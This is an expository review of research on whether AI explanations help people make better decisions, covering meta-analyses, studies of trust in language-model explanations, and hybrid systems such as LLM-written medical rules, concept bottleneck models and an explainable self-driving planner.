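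The review covered 29 comparisons, mostly from around 2020. In 21 of them, explanations did not produce complementary performance, in which a person and a program together do better than either alone. Most of these 21 used feature attributions, for tasks such as predicting someone's income, detecting fake reviews or judging whether a defendant would reoffend. Three others showed complementary performance, but they also showed it when people saw only the program's advice and its confidence in that advice. In the remaining five, the explanations themselves seemed to help.

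### How much an explanation adds to the advice

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary that gives more weight to more precise results. All the experiments measured how often people classified items correctly. People who had both advice and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but better than people with advice alone by only 0.09 standard deviations.

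If scores follow a bell curve, the smaller figure means that the middle person in a group with explanations would outscore about 54% of the people who had only the advice, compared with 50% if the explanations had no effect.

Even that gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, checking for problems such as poorly documented random assignment or selective reporting.

| Risk of bias | Gain from adding explanations to advice (standard deviations) |
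|---|---|
| Low | 0.05, not statistically significant |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Feature attributions, examples and counterfactual explanations did not differ significantly in their effects. The average gain combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so part of it could come from people agreeing more often with programs that were usually right.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions, first with AI predictions alone and then with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to finding melanomas and recognizing harmless lesions, rose from 79.9% with the predictions alone to 82.7% with the explanations. But only 34 improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Haag excluded experiments with this design, in which the same people work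 with several kinds of support, because what they learn in one phase can carry over to the next.

The other study appears in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the pixels that had influenced the prediction. The prediction added about 1.3 correct readings per surgeon, and the map added about 0.2 more, a gain that was not statistically significant.

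Effects on trust vary too. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review in which clear, clinically relevant explanations could increase clinicians' trust, while confusing or demanding ones had no effect or reduced it.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied how such explanations affect high-school graduates who knew some science but could not easily check the answers. Each participant saw eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. They were divided into five groups of 25.

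| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| A summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

A one-sided argument led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, as expected from the explanation effect. When people saw arguments on both sides, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

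Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments really helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and that written reasoning raised acceptance of both. Their figures do not fully support this. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it helped people tell them apart as well as the two-sided arguments did. People shown the summary did slightly better than people shown no explanation, on both right and wrong answers. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

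Participants were most likely to say that an explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer when they saw a one-sided argument (83%), and least likely when they saw R1's full reasoning (56.5%). Yet a different model had written the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so they could not describe how R1 worked. Feeling that they understood the AI was also a poor guide to whether its answer was right. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

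Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared explanations with the evidence itself. They asked 162 people to check answers to questions about three articles on wildlife research, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 70% of the answers were right. One group had the whole article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation from a language model.

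| Support | Answers accepted | Accuracy of judgements | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 71.5% | 85.7% | 26% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 64.7% | 83.1% | 19% | 33.0 |
| Explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | 60% | 25.4 |

The fourth column can be calculated from the two before it. Accepting a right answer raises acceptance and accuracy equally, so the difference between them depends only on the wrong answers. If people accept a share w of the wrong answers, then acceptance minus accuracy is 0.3w − 0.3(1 − w), or 0.6w − 0.3. For the explanation group, the difference is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so w is about 0.60.

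The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. The people with explanations accepted far more wrong answers, but they made up for it by accepting almost every right one. Reviewers who want to catch an AI system's mistakes would do much worse with the explanations, although they would finish sooner.

The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, although it sometimes objected to wrong ones anyway. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, so people mistook a one-sided argument for an independent check. The effect was also concentrated in answers that were lists or summaries. For short facts, such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups.

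### When the user can check the answer

Fok and Weld propose that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user check the advice. Suppose a program reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the program or solve the maze. If the program highlights a path, the user can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the maze may still have another way out.

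The same kind of explanation can let readers check a program's answer in one task but not in another. If a program answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader doesn't need to check anything else. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights some words of praise, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may call the film terrible at the end.

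On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was unfaithful, but a reader could still use it to check the sum. A list of all the weights in a large model would be a faithful explanation that didn't help a reader check anything. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) also points out that even a faithful account of a model's reasoning can make an error hard to find. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations are useful for other purposes, such as debugging a model or learning its strengths and weaknesses over time.

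Fok and Weld's 29 comparisons fit the proposal. All five explanations that allowed checking produced complementary performance, and none of the other 24 clearly did. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so they could easily have judged an explanation checkable because it had helped. A stricter test would have independent judges rate whether each explanation allowed checking before anyone used it.

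Later experiments give the proposal some support. Irons and colleagues gave some groups the article or its paragraphs to check the answers against, and those groups caught far more errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people were best at finding the faulty step in a model's reasoning when they could explore the reasoning as an interactive graph.

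People also check more when it takes little effort. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of them wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, and 64% of them opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that only provided links, 10% to 28% of people clicked them.

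Participants in this experiment used the system's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. Explaining the verdict or the system's uncertainty did not significantly change these figures, but explanations reduced the share of people who opened all the evidence from 83% to 55–57%. The experiment had no group without evidence, so it does not show how much the evidence helped. The only alternative to using a verdict was to "do more research", which made it easy to turn down doubtful advice.

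People can still miss errors when the information they need is in front of them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), users reviewed a record of the steps an AI agent had taken and overlooked small but important errors. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, users found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not noticeably more accurate.

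People are also less critical of reasoning that leads to a conclusion they share. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants' trust in flawed reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and those who trusted it more noticed fewer errors. The order in which people work may also matter. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), participants did tasks with a language model that gave them planted misinformation. Those who were misled least tended to read the task carefully first, then check the model's response and continue more independently, while those who were misled most kept returning to the model's text.

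Two results fit the proposal less well. In the exam experiment, people who said they could not solve a problem judged 58.9% of the answers correctly with R1's full reasoning, compared with 46.7% without it. The dermatologists also improved on average, although no explanation could prove that a lesion was a melanoma. Both groups may have been able to check parts of the explanation, such as a line of algebra or a visible feature of the skin. Fok and Weld treat checking as a matter of degree, which is consistent with these results but makes the proposal harder to refute.

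Most of these experiments lasted only one session, so they provide little evidence about learning. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that explanations can direct people's attention to the most informative features of a case and help them learn when to rely on the program. Gregor and Benbasat's review suggests that explanations can have such benefits. But to learn, people need to find out how their decisions turned out, which can take years in lending or criminal justice.

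Predictions about people are the hardest to check at the time of a decision. A judge can confirm that a program has the right number of prior offences for a defendant, but no explanation can show whether the defendant will offend again.

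## Present systems that reuse expert-system methods

Explanations seem to help most when people can check them. Several recent systems combine a learned model with a method from expert systems, which gives users something to check. Users can read the expert-system part, but the learned model remains as hard to explain as before.

| Design | Readable part | Unexplained part |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes rules, which then make the decisions | The rules and their history | Why the language model chose those rules |
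| A neural network detects named concepts, and a simple formula combines them | The formula | How the network detects the concepts |
| A catalogue matches users' questions with types of explanation | The catalogue | The model that the explanations are about |
| A language model puts a record into words | The record | Why the language model chose those words |

### Language models that write rules

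Physicians supplied MYCIN's rules, and programmers had to enter them. In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model supplies and enters the rules. The system starts with a table of patients' measurements and a yes-or-no outcome to predict, such as depression.

1. A statistical program summarises how each measurement relates to the outcome in the training records.
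2. Separately, the language model suggests a threshold for each measurement, with a medical reason and a level of confidence.
3. The language model uses both sources to write a first set of rules as a short program in Python.
4. It then sees a sample of the cases that the rules got wrong, including some that the previous version got right, and makes a small change to a threshold, weight or condition.
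5. The system repeats step 4 and saves every version that passes its technical checks, along with a written reason for the change. A version stays in the record even if it performs worse than the last one.
6. The version that does best on a separate set of records becomes the final program.

The language model plays no part in decisions about new patients. A physician can follow the conditions that led to a prediction, as in a MYCIN trace, and also look up when and why each condition was added to the program. In one run on intensive-care records, the first version identified about 95% of the positive cases but correctly classified only about 15% of the negative ones. Later revisions reduced this imbalance, and the system selected the tenth version.

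The written reasons are less dependable than the rules. XPLAIN generated its code from the same facts it cited in its justifications. Here the language model writes the code and the reason side by side, so one could be right and the other wrong. The automatic checks catch faults such as undefined names but do not test whether the medical reason is correct.

Xu and colleagues mainly compared methods by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. With ten training records, the language model's rules scored 0.623 for depression and 0.685 on the intensive-care task. CORELS, the method behind the rule list for predicting arrests, scored 0.411 and 0.520 and stayed behind at every larger training size. With more records, several statistical models and neural networks overtook the language model's rules.

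A program that always answered yes provides a baseline for these scores. It would find every positive case, and half of its predictions would be right because half of the test cases were positive. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.667, higher than the 0.623 for depression. In a comparison of language models with 1,000 training records, GPT-5.5 produced the depression rules with the best F1, 0.664. These rules were easy to read, but they identified 89.9% of the positive cases and only 19.2% of the negative ones, for an accuracy of about 55%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

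In that comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max wrote more balanced rules than GPT-5.5 from the same kind of evidence. The saved versions show how each program developed, but not why GPT-5.5 leaned towards answering yes.

### Networks that report named concepts

A readable model for images needs a network to detect things people can name, because individual pixels, unlike blood test results, mean little on their own. A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether concepts such as "yellow legs" are present, then bases its answer only on those estimates.

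Developers used to choose the concepts in advance, often with the help of a language model. This produced some that no photograph could show, such as "warm to the touch" for skin lesions. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, instead took the concepts from an existing image classifier:

1. They trained a second network to break the classifier's internal values down into features, only a few of which are active for any one picture.
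2. GPT-4.1 compared ten pictures that strongly activated a feature with ten that did not, and gave the feature a name.
3. GPT-4.1 then marked whether the named concept was present in each of up to about 1,000 pictures.
4. The researchers used these labels to train a new layer to detect the concepts, and added a weighted sum that turns them into an answer.

The user sees how much each concept contributed, which is its detected strength multiplied by its weight. In one case, the model mistook a skin lesion for basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero gave the correct diagnosis. A dermatologist could find this error much as the expert in the TEIRESIAS demonstration traced a wrong organism to one rule.

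The table shows the cost in accuracy when about five concepts, on average, account for at least 95% of the total contribution.

| Task | Original classifier | Concept model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% |
| 7 types of skin lesion | 79.4% | 72.8% |
| 1,000 general categories | 76.2% | 72.2% |

De Santis acknowledges in MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* that opaque models still perform better.

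A more serious problem is that a concept can carry information beyond what its name describes. Suppose a network analyses engine sounds and outputs a number for "spluttering". If the number tends to be 0.8 when the filter is clogged and 0.9 when the fuel pump is faulty, the next step can use that difference to tell the faults apart, even if the engines splutter equally. The explanation would mention only spluttering. Researchers call this information leakage.

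De Santis and colleagues tested for leakage by replacing the concepts with random words. In one earlier method, random words gave almost the same accuracy on birds as the original classifier, even with only one or two concepts per prediction. That method had labelled each concept only in pictures of the species it was supposed to describe, so learning the concept was nearly the same as learning the species. In the new method, real concepts did better than random words when explanations used three to five concepts, but about the same with ten or more. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

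Even without leakage, the explanation covers only what happens after the network detects the concepts. It shows that the blue-gray nests led to the wrong diagnosis, but not why the network detected them. De Santis and colleagues note that researchers still have no systematic way to check whether a network has learned a concept as intended.

### Concepts in a self-driving car

In September 2026, researchers from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional published a similar design, CW-Net, in *Nature*. They inserted it into the middle of a car's planner, the neural network that chooses a path. According to the MIT News article *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, they trained it on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes. CW-Net turns the planner's internal values into concepts such as "close to cyclist", which the last stage of the planner must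 use to choose the path. A display shows the concepts to the person in the driver's seat as the car moves.

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes two cases from the road tests. In the first, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was falsely detecting a stopped vehicle.

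In the second case, the car stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had accounted for the cyclist. The display indicated that the planner had not, so the driver became more cautious. Later analysis found that a separate emergency system had applied the brakes.

Watching the car had encouraged a mistaken belief, which both explanations corrected. In a larger online study with simulated driving, CW-Net's explanations also made people without special training significantly better at predicting what the car would do. Tomov puts the difference in driving performance at less than 1%. However, the team used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps, so there may have been more errors for the display to expose than in a better system.

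Tomov, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The cyclist case shows that this is true only when the planner brakes. The display could not identify the emergency system as the cause, because CW-Net does not explain that system. TEIRESIAS had a similar gap when separate code made the final choice of drugs.

The concepts are faithful in the sense that the planner uses them, but a neural network still derives them from camera and laser data. The display could show that the planner had detected a stopped vehicle beside the cone, but not what in the scene had caused the mistake. Tomov attributes the mistake to past training data, but that explanation comes from the engineers rather than from CW-Net.

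### Questions as a specification

MYCIN's explanation facility grew out of a debugging command, so the records the program already kept largely determined which questions it could answer. In *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), Chari, Gruen and colleagues recommend designing the explanation facility alongside the rest of the system, because it may need information that the system would not otherwise keep.

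One way to do this is to start from a list of questions. In *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao and colleagues presented a bank of questions that users might ask about a learned model. For the three-input car model, they could include:

- **Input:** What records did the developers train it on?
- **Performance:** How often is it wrong?
- **Why not:** Why does it not suspect the battery?
- **What if:** What would it predict if the filter were new?
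- **How to still be this:** How much could the facts change without changing the result?

*Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) lists what a system needs in order to give each of nine types of explanation. An ontology is a formal catalogue of concepts and their relations that a program can search. This one gives each type of explanation a typical question and a set of conditions. For example, a case-based explanation answers "To what other situations has this recommendation been applied?" and requires at least one similar earlier case that had an explanation. If a hospital keeps no such cases, designers can find out before building the system that it won't be able to answer this question.

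The catalogue records what a system must have, and users benefit indirectly by getting the right kind of answer. But their questions may not fit its categories. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) describes a healthcare project whose participants asked about their own work in more specific terms than the question bank used, so the designers had to translate between the two. The question bank drew on interviews with 20 designers at IBM. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) points out that these interviews covered the designers' past experience with users, not the use of a particular system.

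Meeting the conditions also does not make an explanation faithful. An explanation may cite a similar earlier case that the hospital has on file, even if that case played no part in the model's prediction.

### Putting a record into words

Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025), in *MetaExplainer*, built a system that uses the ontology to answer questions about a model for predicting diabetes. A user might ask why diabetes is more likely in a woman who is 60 and has a body mass index (BMI) of 28. The system answers in three stages:

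1. A language model turns the question into a formal query. It picks out the age and BMI, and identifies the question as a request for a contrast.
2. The program looks up a suitable method in the ontology, in this case SHAP, and runs it on the diabetes model.
3. Another language model turns the resulting table of scores into a written answer, following a template for that type of explanation.

*An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024), an earlier account of the system, notes that the system keeps the output of every stage. A developer can therefore tell whether a bad answer came from misreading the question, from SHAP or from the wording.

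All three stages had weaknesses. The formal queries had an F1 of 59%, so the system could easily give a good answer to a question the user had not asked. SHAP's scores had a faithfulness rating of 0.71. The written answers scored only 25% on a separate measure of faithfulness to the results supplied to the language model. That measure was designed for answers based on passages of text, so it may score summaries of tables too low. Still, the low score does not support Chari and colleagues' conclusion that the wording stays close to the results.

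More than 90% of the 20 students and researchers who tried the system responded positively when asked about trust. People can trust a fluent answer even when it doesn't match the underlying record, so someone has to compare the two directly.

The car model shows how such a check could work. SHAP gave the filter's age a score of 3.2 and the spluttering 0.3, relative to a car with a new filter and no spluttering. Suppose a language model writes: "The model identifies the filter as the likely fault mainly because it is four years old and has trapped a lot of dirt. The spluttering is also strong evidence."

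| Claim in the text | Entry in the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The filter's age was the main reason | 3.2 out of a total of 3.5 | Supported |
| The filter has trapped a lot of dirt | None | Added |
| The spluttering is strong evidence | 0.3 out of a total of 3.5 | Exaggerated |

Checking each claim in the text against the record catches additions and exaggerations. The checker must also check each item in the record against the text to catch omissions. Here the text omits the car used for comparison, although a different car could have reversed the role of the filter's age.

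The addition about dirt is easy to miss because it is probably true, but it is a justification drawn from general knowledge about cars, and the text is supposed to describe what the model did. A second language model used as a checker might accept it for the same reason the first one wrote it. A stricter test is to swap the two scores and ask for a new description. If the new description still gives the filter's age as the main reason, the language model is relying on general knowledge about cars instead of the record.

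MYCIN avoided the problem by filling in fixed phrases, which left no room for additions. Fixed phrases are still the safest choice when exact content matters more than style. A language model could also write the text around fixed statements of the figures, as long as the user can see which parts come from the record.

None of these checks tests the record itself. MetaExplainer could also explain predictions with extracted rules, but the rules' fidelity to the diabetes model was only 0.31, so even a perfect description of them would describe the model poorly.

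### What ended most expert systems

Expert systems declined mainly because they were expensive to build, failed outside the area their rules covered and were hard to keep up to date. Language models have eased the first problem more clearly than the other two.

Builders of expert systems had to interview experts, turn their answers into rules and test the result, and the experts often could not explain their own decisions. A language model can now suggest rules within minutes. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, adding a language model's medical suggestions to the statistics made the results vary less between small samples of patients, which is some evidence that the suggestions contained useful knowledge. Naming and labelling cost De Santis and colleagues about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $44 for the 278 bird concepts.

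The saving is not universal, since CW-Net needed a huge set of labelled driving scenes. Checking the rules also takes work. A physician who could not explain a rule had at least used it on patients, whereas a language model's rule may never have been used on any. Xu and colleagues ran their tests on past records, and they acknowledge that such tests cannot replace trials in hospitals.

Someone using the two-rule car program for an electric car would still have to say whether the engine had spluttered, because the rules don't cover cars without a fuel filter. Rules written by a language model are brittle in the same way once the language model is no longer involved. The programs in *Medical Heuristic Learning* return a yes or no for every possible set of measurements, however unusual the patient. Xu and colleagues tested the programs on patients from the same databases that supplied the training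 records, so the results do not show how well the programs would work elsewhere.

Language models have made explanation systems better at handling questions phrased in different ways. MYCIN relied on keywords and fixed sentence patterns, while MetaExplainer accepts questions in the user's own words. MetaExplainer had a high error rate, but it used language models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

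XCON, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computers for its customers, had about 6,200 rules by 1987. That year, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that about half of the rules changed annually and that the program was becoming harder to modify.

Xu and colleagues tested whether a language model could take over such work. In 2016, physicians changed the definition of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from one based on signs of inflammation (SIRS) to one based on failing organs (SOFA). The researchers simulated this change by replacing the SIRS data in a set of intensive-care records with SOFA data. The language model then either revised its old rules or wrote new ones, using only 40 new training records.

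| | Revised rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases identified | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Negative cases identified | 28.7% | 37.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 58.9% | 59.1% |

The revised rules had a higher F1 (0.685, compared with 0.665) and beat the other revised models on that measure. But they were no more accurate overall than the new rules, because they caught more positive cases but also raised more false alarms. The experiment shows that a language model can revise a small set of rules and leave a record of every change, but not that one could maintain thousands of rules for years, as XCON's programmers had to. A hospital would also need someone to read the revisions and decide whether the extra false alarms were acceptable.
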